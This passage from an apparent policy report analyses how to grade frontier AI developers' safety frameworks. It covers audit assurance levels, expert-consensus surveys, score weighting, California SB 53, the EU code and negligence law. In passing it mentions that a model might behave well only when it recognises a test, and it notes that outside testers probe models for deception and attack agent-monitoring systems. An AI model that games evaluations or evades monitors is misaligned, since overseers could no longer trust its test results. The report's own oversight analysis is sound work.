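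The 2023 statement recommended audits before deployment, but a developer can later change a system without retraining the model, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool. An audit's conclusions can therefore become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and the certification to lapse when those conditions change. They propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, starting a new review after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

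They suggest that the board and relevant executives get the full report, and that the public get a standard summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of confidence. If the company writes the summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair, since the company could otherwise publish only the flattering parts.

It is less clear what should follow a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend remedies, and to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A safety framework also needs to settle whether the developer may release the model anyway. A strict criterion could require the developer to hold the model back until the auditor confirms that any serious problem is fixed. It is uncertain how many experts would support this, since those in the survey on thresholds only mildly favoured pausing when a developer lacks adequate safeguards.

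Finally, an auditor needs criteria to audit against. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues still found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits, a gap that participants in the 2023 workshop had complained about. Some audits will measure a company mainly against its own policies. This can become circular, because a developer with an undemanding framework would easily pass and then earn credit for having commissioned the audit.

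A criterion that settled these questions might read: "Before each major release, an independent auditor tests the model with and without its safeguards, the public receives a summary that the auditor has approved, and the developer does not release the model until the auditor confirms that any serious problems are fixed." In 2023, 98% of respondents agreed with the general idea of an audit. Each added detail could reduce that support, and nobody has measured by how much.

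### Deciding what counts as evidence

A grader can look for a promise to commission audits, proof that an audit took place, or signs that audits led a developer to fix something. Stelling and colleagues, of the research nonprofit SaferAI, look only for the promise. They grade only safety frameworks, because a framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. This also avoids favouring large companies that publish a lot. Under their rules, "we will" scores higher than "we may consider", and a framework that never mentions a practice gets 0% for it.

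For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade nine AI companies. The index's section on risk assessment covers what the companies did with their current flagship models, not what they promised to do. A developer that promises audits but skips them could therefore do well with SaferAI and badly in the index. Both approaches are reasonable, but a criterion that just reads "third-party audits" leaves the grader to choose between judging commitments and judging actions.

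A rubric may also have to leave out practices that experts strongly support if outsiders lack the evidence to grade them. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, mostly from public information. Information security was one of the better-supported areas in the 2023 survey, but the institute left out spending on the security of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) because companies rarely disclose it.

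For audits, a grader can at least ask for specific facts. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers who the evaluator is, what the evaluation includes, and what limits the developer put on access and publication. The Future of Life Institute also asks companies in a questionnaire about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company and commercial dependence on it. Five of the nine companies responded. For the other four, graders had to rely on public sources and decide how to interpret the lack of a response.

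### Setting levels

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs in the table are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
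| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the workings of one or more systems, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
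| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of testing in an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

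A future survey would be much more useful to graders if it asked experts which of these levels developers should reach, and at what cost, instead of asking again whether audits are good.

The levels still do not translate directly into grades. They measure how much an auditor can know, so a grader who looked only at the level would give full marks to a company whose auditor was highly confident that its safeguards were terrible. An audit may also fit no single level. If a developer offers full access for only two weeks, the audit has the access of AAL-3 but less time than AAL-1 usually involves. The lower level is a safer guide than an average of the two, which would be misleading because an auditor with so little time cannot make much use of the access.

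The scale below is one way to combine the levels with the other parts of the criterion.

| Grade | What the framework promises |
|---|---|
| F | Nothing about outside audits |
| E | That the developer "may" commission one |
| D | An outside audit, without details of the auditor, access or timing |
| C | An AAL-1 audit before each major release |
| B | An AAL-2 audit before each major release, and a public summary that the auditor has approved |
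| A | Everything required for a B, and no release until the auditor confirms that the developer has fixed any serious problem |

Setting the top grade involves a trade-off. If an A required AAL-4, no developer could have earned one honestly in early 2026. Under the feasibility criterion in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, a promise the company cannot keep should lower the grade. Stelling and colleagues set their standard above current practice in AI because regulators and investors may expect the kind of assurance they get from other high-risk industries. A framework can score low on a scale like theirs and still earn a respectable grade on an easier one.

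### Why agreement scores make poor weights

The 2023 survey produced a mean agreement score for every practice, and a grader could use those scores as weights. The table adds up the scores, rounded to one decimal place, for the practices in each of two invented frameworks.

| Framework 1 | Mean | Framework 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.9 | Board risk committee | 1.4 |
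| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.9 | Chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Red teaming | 1.8 | Internal audit | 1.3 |
| | | Governance audits by outsiders | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **5.6** | **Total** | **5.4** |

The two frameworks score almost the same, but they protect against different failures. The first developer is likely to find out if its model is dangerous, but has no independent body to make sure that executives act on the finding. The second has plenty of people who can challenge executives, but no test results for them to use. A third framework with risk assessments, capability evaluations and a board risk committee would score only 5.2, even though it offers some protection against both failures.

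The order of the two frameworks also depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had scored the answers from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2, every mean would be 3 points higher. Framework 1, with three practices, would gain 9 points and reach 14.6. Framework 2, with four, would gain 12 and reach 17.4, which would put it well ahead with no change in the experts' opinions.

Adding up agreement scores also favors developers that make more promises. All but six of the 50 practices have a mean score of at least 1.0, so almost any extra promise adds more than half as many points as a pre-deployment risk assessment. The second developer could overtake the first just by promising to avoid hype about AGI, which scored 1.2.

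Experts may all agree with a practice because it is cheap and harmless, even if it does little, so agreement doesn't show how important the practice is. A practice's weight in the grade should reflect how much worse a framework would be without it, given everything else in the framework. Researchers could ask experts about this directly, for example by showing them pairs of frameworks that differ in one or two practices and asking which would leave less risk.

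A grader also has to decide how to combine scores. Alaga and colleagues point out that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. They therefore suggest multiplying the scores for the rubric's three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) instead of adding them. A framework that scores 0.1 out of 1 for effectiveness and 1 for each of the others has an average of 0.7 but a product of 0.1. One that scores 0.5 on all three has a lower average (0.5) but a higher product (0.125).

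The formula they offer as a possibility also gives each category a weight:

(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

These weights cannot change how the frameworks rank. The formula equals w₁w₂w₃ multiplied by the three scores, so changing a weight multiplies every framework's result by the same factor. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power, as in effectiveness² × adherence × assurance.

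Stelling and colleagues sometimes take the higher of two scores instead. For information security, a developer can earn credit either by describing its measures and showing that they are sufficient or by having a third party verify them thoroughly. Taking the higher score makes sense when both routes achieve the same thing. Multiplying scores makes more sense when one practice is nearly useless without another, as capability evaluations are without someone who can act on the results. A survey that asks about each practice separately cannot show which relationship holds.

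### How the 2024 rubric uses expert opinion

Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung worked on the 2023 survey before writing the 2024 rubric with Alaga. The rubric has seven broad criteria rather than a checklist of the survey's 50 practices. The criteria fall into three categories that roughly match the goals developers had agreed to at the Seoul summit.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
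|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and for measures that fail? | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? | 4 |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and autonomy? | 2 |
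| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework and how the company carries it out? | 2 |

Expert agreement is one of the 21 indicators and counts towards credibility, alongside clear causal pathways and empirical evidence for them. Alaga and colleagues rank it below empirical evidence because experts might be biased, and they consider even a consensus only weak evidence that a framework works. They cite the 2023 survey in a footnote as a sign that experts in this field can agree remarkably closely.

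A grader could not use the survey for this indicator. Grading it requires knowing whether experts believe a particular framework would keep risks acceptable, and no developer had published a framework when the survey took place in spring 2023. The grader would need to ask a new group of experts who had read the framework.

Alaga and colleagues also argue that following best practice is not enough for a good grade on credibility. They suggest that an ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that the models are safe. If so, a developer could adopt all 50 practices from the survey and still deserve a poor grade. Best practice has a smaller role under robustness, where graders check whether the company keeps its framework up to date.

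Third-party model audits have no indicator of their own. The two indicators for external scrutiny cover expert reviews of the framework and audits of how the company implements it, ideally every year. A grader could count model audits under robustness, as one of several complementary ways to assess risk, but another grader might not. The broad criteria allow for approaches that nobody has thought of yet, but they also lead to more disagreement between graders. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge this and expect graders to struggle with the middle of the scale in particular, where a B means that a framework "mostly" satisfies a criterion and a C that it satisfies the "core aspects".

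Experts have a much larger part in applying the rubric. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

- In a survey, ideally more than 20 independent experts grade each criterion from A to F and give their reasons. This is the cheapest method, but the experts see only what the company has made public.
- In a Delphi study, the experts also discuss the grades in a workshop and can then revise them. The workshop lets them test one another's arguments, but it gives up some of the anonymity that normally protects a Delphi study, and Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may follow leading experts instead of the best arguments.
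- In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. This is the best way to judge whether a company has the people, money and incentives to keep its promises. It also takes the most time and depends on the company's cooperation, and the company may be the one that hires the auditors.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" recommends publishing a grade for each of its seven criteria. Grading all 21 indicators would often take too long, and a single overall grade would hide too much detail.

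### Where SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute get their criteria

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and others published in 2025, which combines methods from older high-risk industries with newer ones from AI. Stelling and colleagues gave each of four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) a quarter of the total weight, and set the weights within each area by their own judgement of what matters. They did not use the 2023 survey to select or weight the criteria.

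The resulting weights differ greatly from the survey's scores. SaferAI gives a board committee that oversees risk decisions three times the weight of an executive risk officer, although the 2023 respondents rated the two almost identically. The committee counts for half of the oversight section, which makes up a fifth of governance, and governance is a quarter of the total, so the committee's weight is 2.5% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25). The officer counts for a sixth of a section of the same size, or about 0.8%. Part of the difference comes from how SaferAI arranged its sections, since the officer shares a section with five other criteria and the committee with only one.

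SaferAI also divides outside scrutiny much more finely than the survey did. One criterion covers whether the company involves external auditors, and at least eight others cover particular tasks for third parties, such as checking risk models or repeating the company's tests. Developers can therefore see more precisely what to improve, but a firm promise can still earn a high score even if the auditors turn out to be incompetent or too close to the company. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation, because they score whether a framework contains a commitment and cannot judge how well the company would carry it out.

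SaferAI's researchers did the grading themselves. One scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can find the passage in question. SaferAI discloses that it helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the developer G42.

The Future of Life Institute selected the 37 indicators for its summer 2026 index. It carried over 35 from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. For the part on safety frameworks, it adopted SaferAI's four areas as indicators and used evidence SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI has overlooked something important about frameworks, the index may well omit it too.

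Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew. The institute showed them relevant laws and the EU's code of practice as background, but told them to use their own judgement instead of treating these as a rubric. It set no weights for the indicators within an area, so one expert could give the most weight to independent testing and another to bug bounties.

The index still gives its six areas equal weight. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the areas, so safety frameworks, with four indicators, count as much as information sharing, with ten. If an expert treats all indicators in an area equally, each safety-framework indicator is worth about 4.2% of the total (1/6 × 1/4) and each information-sharing indicator about 1.7% (1/6 × 1/10).

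### Choosing criteria and applying them

Rubrics can all claim the support of experts while using them for quite different jobs.

| Rubric | Who chose the criteria | Who sets the weights | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | The three researchers | Nobody; they suggest a possible formula | Outside experts or auditors, as proposed |
| SaferAI | Its researchers, from a framework based on other industries and AI | Its researchers | Its researchers |
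| Future of Life Institute | The institute, partly from SaferAI | Each expert within an area; the areas count equally | Seven outside experts |

None of these rubrics used a survey to choose its criteria. The institute had already drawn up the index's 37 indicators, and the seven panel members mainly contributed their expertise in judging companies against them. Their participation is not evidence that they consider those indicators the right ones.

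When an expert misreads a framework, other graders can read the same passage and correct the mistake, but if the people who choose the criteria leave out something important, every grader will miss it, however careful they are. Agreement between graders is therefore a test of how clear the criteria are, but only weak evidence that they are the right ones.

Even that test is hard to run on the published ratings. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means everyone gave a C or some gave an A and others an F. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably removed some errors but also hid how far they had differed at first. Brundage and colleagues propose that watchdogs measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Graders of safety frameworks could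 easily do this by having two people score the same document separately and publishing both sets of scores.

It is harder to get an independent opinion on the criteria themselves, because the field is small and the same people contribute to several of the sources. Stuart Russell answered the 2023 survey and sits on the index's panel. Anderljung worked on the survey, the 2024 rubric and the paper on audits. Two of SaferAI's graders also helped write that paper. When these sources favour the same practice, a grader should not treat each one as independent support for it, though the overlap is not a sign of anything improper.

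## Whether consensus can serve as a standard

A grader could mark down any framework that lacks the practices most experts favour. None of the rubrics above works this way, but California law already refers to "industry-consensus best practices", and the European Union's code of practice defines best practice by what developers accept.

### What consensus offers

Agreement across sectors makes a demand hard to dismiss as partisan. In a 2023 survey, 50 of 51 respondents favoured third-party model audits, including at least 24 of the 25 who worked for developers and at least 25 of the other 26. A developer that refuses an audit therefore has to explain why it disagrees with people who do the same work, not only with campaigners.

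Consensus also identifies minimum practices that a regulator can require now, such as assessing a model's risks, even if it is unsettled whether developers need a chief risk officer. The regulator can set these requirements before there is any outcome data, which matters because waiting for that data could mean waiting for a catastrophe.

Some fields never reach consensus. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have left the field sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. The article adds that reasonableness works well as a legal standard when people share norms, and less well otherwise. A survey can at least show which AI safety practices experts agree on, if only as general ideas.

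### What medicine learned about expert agreement

One objection is that experts' agreement on a practice doesn't show that it works. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. The main American heart associations label each recommendation in their guidelines with how strongly doctors should follow it and how good the evidence is. Consistent results from good randomised trials get the highest evidence label, and expert opinion gets the lowest. A strong recommendation can still depend on opinion alone, but readers can see from the evidence label when it does.

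Doctors have good reason to rank opinion so low. In the 1980s, they commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on about 1,500 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Doctors largely stopped prescribing the drugs for this purpose.

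Both of the doctors' starting facts were true. Their mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths.

Support for some AI safety practices relies on a similar chain of reasoning. Red teamers find harmful answers, the developer trains the model to stop giving them, the rate of harmful answers in tests falls, and people infer that the risk of catastrophe has fallen too. That inference may be right, but a model that had only learned to behave well when it recognised a test would produce the same improvement.

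The best reply is that doctors had to treat patients before the trial's results were in, and regulators are in a similar position. If they ignore expert opinion, they will probably rely on something worse, such as whatever developers find convenient. This is a convincing argument for using consensus provisionally, but a weaker one for leaving it untested, because doctors corrected their mistake only by running a trial. Deaths after heart attacks were common enough to count within a year. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, so a mistaken consensus on AI safety could last much longer.

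Researchers can still test some of the intermediate steps. For example, they can plant known faults in a model and count how many an audit finds. Graders could also borrow medicine's two labels, marking a criterion as both "strongly recommended" and "based on expert opinion". The 2024 rubric already ranks expert agreement below empirical evidence, but it does not label its own criteria by the quality of their evidence.

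### When experts share a mistake

Experts may agree because they reached the same view independently or because they all read the same few papers. Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may infer that it is true from experts' agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This requires ruling out other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias, or evidence that misleads everybody.

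Experts may also agree in public for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller describes a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. An anonymous survey is less prone to this than a joint statement, because nobody has to sign a common text and dissenting answers appear in the totals.

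According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts, several different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The 2023 survey does poorly on shared standards. Participants at its workshop said the field lacked agreed definitions and suitable criteria for judging audits. The survey does somewhat better on diversity, since it covered companies, universities and civil society, though few respondents came from outside AI. It is hard to judge the survey on lines of evidence because respondents did not give their reasons.

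The independence of experts' opinions matters more than the number of experts. The formula for repeated answers from one person also applies to experts whose opinions are correlated. If the correlation between any two experts were 0.2 (an invented figure), 51 experts would be equivalent to about 51 / (1 + 50 × 0.2) = 4.6 independent opinions. Asking 500 similar experts would raise this only to about 5. Asking a few people who had learned about risk elsewhere would be far more useful.

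Outside checks on developers have some support from partly independent sources. SaferAI, whose criteria are mostly borrowed from older industries, calls for them. Government testers have found real faults, and respondents to the 2024 survey, few of whom came from industry, reached a similar view. The 2023 researchers also borrowed ideas from older industries, so these sources are not fully separate, but they differ enough to make a shared mistake less likely. By contrast, the case for asking developers to avoid hype about AGI depends almost entirely on opinion.

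Miller's subject also differs from the survey's in two ways. Miller follows an account on which a group holds a view when its members have jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's position. The 2023 researchers added up separate answers, and no respondent agreed to defend the total. Miller is also concerned with whether a claim is true, but "Developers should commission audits" combines a claim about what audits achieve with a judgement that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Even perfectly informed experts would have special authority only on what audits achieve.

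### Companies that help to set their own standard

About half the respondents in 2023 (25 of 51) worked for developers, whose frameworks a grader would then judge by the survey's answers. If all 25 supported a practice that had at least 39 supporters in total, at least 14 of the other 26 respondents, a majority, must have supported it too. Even registering large training runs with a government, which had 40 supporters, passes this test. Enterprise risk management, which had 29, does not, so developers' staff could in principle have supplied most of its support.

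Developers' staff may also have lowered the scores of some practices. For example, they rated notifying a government before release lower than other respondents did, so leaving them out would probably have raised its score. A grader should therefore worry at least as much about the practices they pushed down the list as about those they pushed up.

One argument for including developers' staff in these surveys is that they know things outsiders do not, such as how long a test takes and which safeguards break a product. A standard written without their input could require things that are impossible to do. A reasonable compromise is to survey them but report their answers separately, so that readers can see which practices have support from people with no stake in the outcome.

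Developers would still have influenced the questions even if their responses were not counted, because the 50 statements were less likely to include a practice that no company had considered.

### A floor that may be too low

Consensus tends to form around practices that nobody has a strong reason to oppose, and people usually oppose a practice because it burdens them. The least demanding version of each idea may therefore score highest in a survey. A standard based on those scores could fall well short of what the risk requires, especially if the 2026 Delphi panel is right about how much danger would remain after pragmatic mitigations.

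The floor in 2023 was higher than this suggests. It included board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which developers did not appear to have, so requiring what experts already agreed on would probably have meant real changes for them. A floor also improves safety most at the least careful developer, which may pose the greatest danger.

Treating consensus as a minimum works only if developers still have a reason to exceed it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If such a body certified developers on the agreed practices alone, they would lose much of their legal incentive to do more.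 Ball wants several bodies to compete, partly on their technical standards, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Whether these safeguards would be enough depends heavily on who writes the criteria.

### "Industry-consensus best practices" in California

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), such a developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

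The law requires developers to describe their approach to "industry-consensus best practices", but it does not define the term or list any such practices, so each developer has to work out which ones count. A company could arguably comply by writing that it reviews common practice every year and adopts what it finds suitable. It would risk a fine if it broke that promise, but the promise would be easy to keep.

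The word "industry" also limits what an expert survey can contribute. Many of the 2023 respondents were outsiders, and developers' staff spoke for themselves, not their employers. A survey in which 98% of experts favour audits is therefore weak evidence that the industry has agreed to them. The legislature did name one practice it considered established, namely creating, using and publishing frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

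### "State of the art" in the European Union

Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. Its glossary defines best practice as what providers of the riskiest general-purpose models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Under these definitions, agreement among developers is not enough to make a practice state of the art.

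A recital in the code says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Signatories must also record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art measure or newer method, and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. This partly addresses the worry that consensus sets too low a standard. A company that points out that all its rivals do the same has shown that it follows best practice, but the code often requires more.

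Someone has to decide where the forefront is, but neither the AI Act nor the code explains how, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They want the answer to come from scientific debate among scholars, civil society and independent experts, with a formal assessment by the AI Office. The Future Society's summary of the memo, published under the same title (2026), gives three examples of ways to validate a claim: peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation (systematically collecting expert judgements).

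Expert surveys could therefore gain a role in European regulation, though the 2023 survey would not suit it well. Eder and colleagues propose that a state-of-the-art measure should be technically feasible, balance effectiveness against burden, and be open to independent scrutiny. The 2023 survey asked about none of these, while the 2024 survey covered effectiveness and, to some extent, feasibility. Risto Uuk, the lead author of the 2024 survey, is also one of the memo's 17 authors. A survey for this purpose would have to describe a specific measure, such as an eight-week audit with access to a model without its safeguards, and ask whether any other measure achieves more for the same burden.

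### Custom and negligence

In the United States, people injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, roughly a failure to take reasonable care. Courts must decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and industry custom is one thing they can consider.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A weather station had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing reports of the morning forecast. Only one tug line supplied radios as a general practice, but in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. The judge accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the final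 say on what care requires.

Hand's reasons are as useful as the rule because they compare cost and benefit, which the 2023 survey did not do. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, it offered great protection, and tugs with long strings of barges were especially vulnerable to bad weather. The ruling was less bold than its reputation suggests, because Hand found no settled custom to overturn. Some tugs had radios and others did not, and he sided with the more careful owners.

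Modern American law treats custom in the same way. Open Casebook quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, under which following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out a finding of negligence. Medicine used to be the main exception, since courts largely let doctors' customary practice define the standard. But a restatement of medical malpractice law completed in 2024 bases the standard on what a reasonable physician would do, as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains, so custom informs the standard but does not determine it.

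Courts treat formal standards similarly. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported cases and found that compliance is almost never conclusive, while failure to comply is rarely enough on its own to prove a case. They expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, which are appearing before engineers have much experience of accidents or settled norms. Such standards will mostly serve as evidence, for example to support an expert witness or show that a precaution was feasible.

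An expert survey would have an even more limited role. Its respondents said what developers should do, not what they do, so it is not evidence of custom. It is closer to expert opinion, which courts also consider, but the opinions that impressed Hand came from the masters of the tows that took shelter, who had formed them "in the very circumstances" and acted on them. Someone who spends 15 seconds on a statement about "powerful models" has not formed an opinion in such circumstances or acted on it.

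The survey could still help show what a developer knew and when. Since May 2023, a frontier developer could not easily claim that nobody had suggested testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. This evidence would help an injured person more than a developer, because a developer that adopted all 50 practices could still have carried them out carelessly. Low expert support for a practice would also be a weak defence, because a court could still require a cheap precaution that would have prevented the harm.

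*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the tugboat ruling to AI, arguing that once a developer has safety logs and risk assessments available, it has a duty to act on them. This is reasonable, but it means that a developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that someone can later use against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, yet warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate. Risk assessments and capability evaluations, which had the strongest support among experts, are among the practices that liability alone could discourage.

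Complying with the newer rules does not remove this exposure. SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so a developer can follow its published framework fully and still lose a negligence case. The EU code likewise states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose experts agree that delaying a new model by six months would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, but would also delay a useful medical treatment by six months. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to wait. AI experts have no special authority on that question, and neither does a developer that would profit from an early release. The people who would bear the risk or miss the treatment should be heard.

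Even the definition of a catastrophe involves such a choice. California's legislature set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage. The 2024 rubric starts at 10,000 deaths, and the 2026 Delphi study at more than a million. A safeguard that seems excessive against a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths might seem essential against the same chance of a million deaths. Experts cannot determine which threshold is correct from technical knowledge alone, and of the three groups that set one, only the legislature is accountable to voters.

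Both laws still leave much of the decision to developers. SB 53 lets them define their own thresholds. Under the EU code, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they must justify them to the AI Office. The code recognises the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and other groups to understand a model's effects, rather than to decide how much risk to run. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider input from stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". That list does not include the public, although the department can consult more widely. By contrast, SB 53 reserves six of the 14 seats on a body planning a public computing cluster for labour organisations and public interest advocates.

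The usual argument against involving the public, that the subject is too technical, has some merit when the question is whether a test can detect a dangerous capability, but is less persuasive when it is how much danger to accept in return for what benefit. In American negligence trials, jurors with no technical training often hear opposing experts and then decide whether a company took reasonable care. However, they do so only after someone has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

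Some questions need both technical and political judgement. Ball describes whether to allow open release of the most advanced models as a matter of "both technocracy and politics". Experts can estimate how easily someone could strip the safeguards from an open model, but whether the gains in research and competition justify that danger is a political question. This may help explain why open-sourcing had more opponents in 2023 than any other practice.

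The experts seem to want other people involved in these decisions. Some respondents in 2023 suggested giving citizens a say in how much risk is acceptable, and those in the survey on thresholds favoured panels that include the people affected. A grader can check whether a framework provides for such input without taking a position on the right level of risk. The EU code already requires each signatory to describe in its framework whether input from outsiders influences the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. A signatory can comply by stating that it doesn't, but a grader could reasonably mark the framework down for that.

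## How the 2023 consensus compares with events up to 2026

More than three years have passed since the 2023 survey, long enough to check whether developers adopted the practices that experts favoured and whether those ranked near the bottom stayed unimportant. Much of the evidence on adoption comes from the questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sent to companies for its summer 2026 index, which covers events up to 3 June. The companies described their own practices, and several did not reply, so the answers probably make the industry look better than it is.

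### Outside testing before release

Third-party model audits had a mean agreement of 1.8. At the time of the survey, OpenAI had announced that it would commission such audits, and Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By 2026, all three companies and Meta had told the Future of Life Institute that independent organisations tested their latest flagship model for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no such tests.

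OpenAI gave the most detail. For GPT-5.5, government institutes in the United States and Britain tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities, and three private organisations tested for hacking skills, biological knowledge and deception. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, lists evaluations carried out before the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

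These tests are a limited form of audit. Two companies reported how long they gave an outside evaluator, and the longest period each reported was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the final decision on what their own model documents include about the findings. Google DeepMind also made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and did not mention them in the model's summary.

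Testers also vary in their independence. The questionnaire defined an independent tester as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI named only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5 because METR lacked the capacity. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions.

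In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, as the peak of current practice. They added that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. In the 2023 statement, "audit" could mean either that outsiders test the model or that they conduct an examination whose author can publish a bad verdict and hold up the release. The leading American developers have adopted outside testing, which is less demanding, but have hardly started on the second kind of audit.

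Some outside scrutiny now goes further than the practices covered in the survey. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and a similar exercise at OpenAI followed in the autumn. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 315 in Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

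It is hard to say how much of this the survey caused. OpenAI had begun before the survey, and the American and British governments later set up testing institutes that gave developers expert testers at no charge.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

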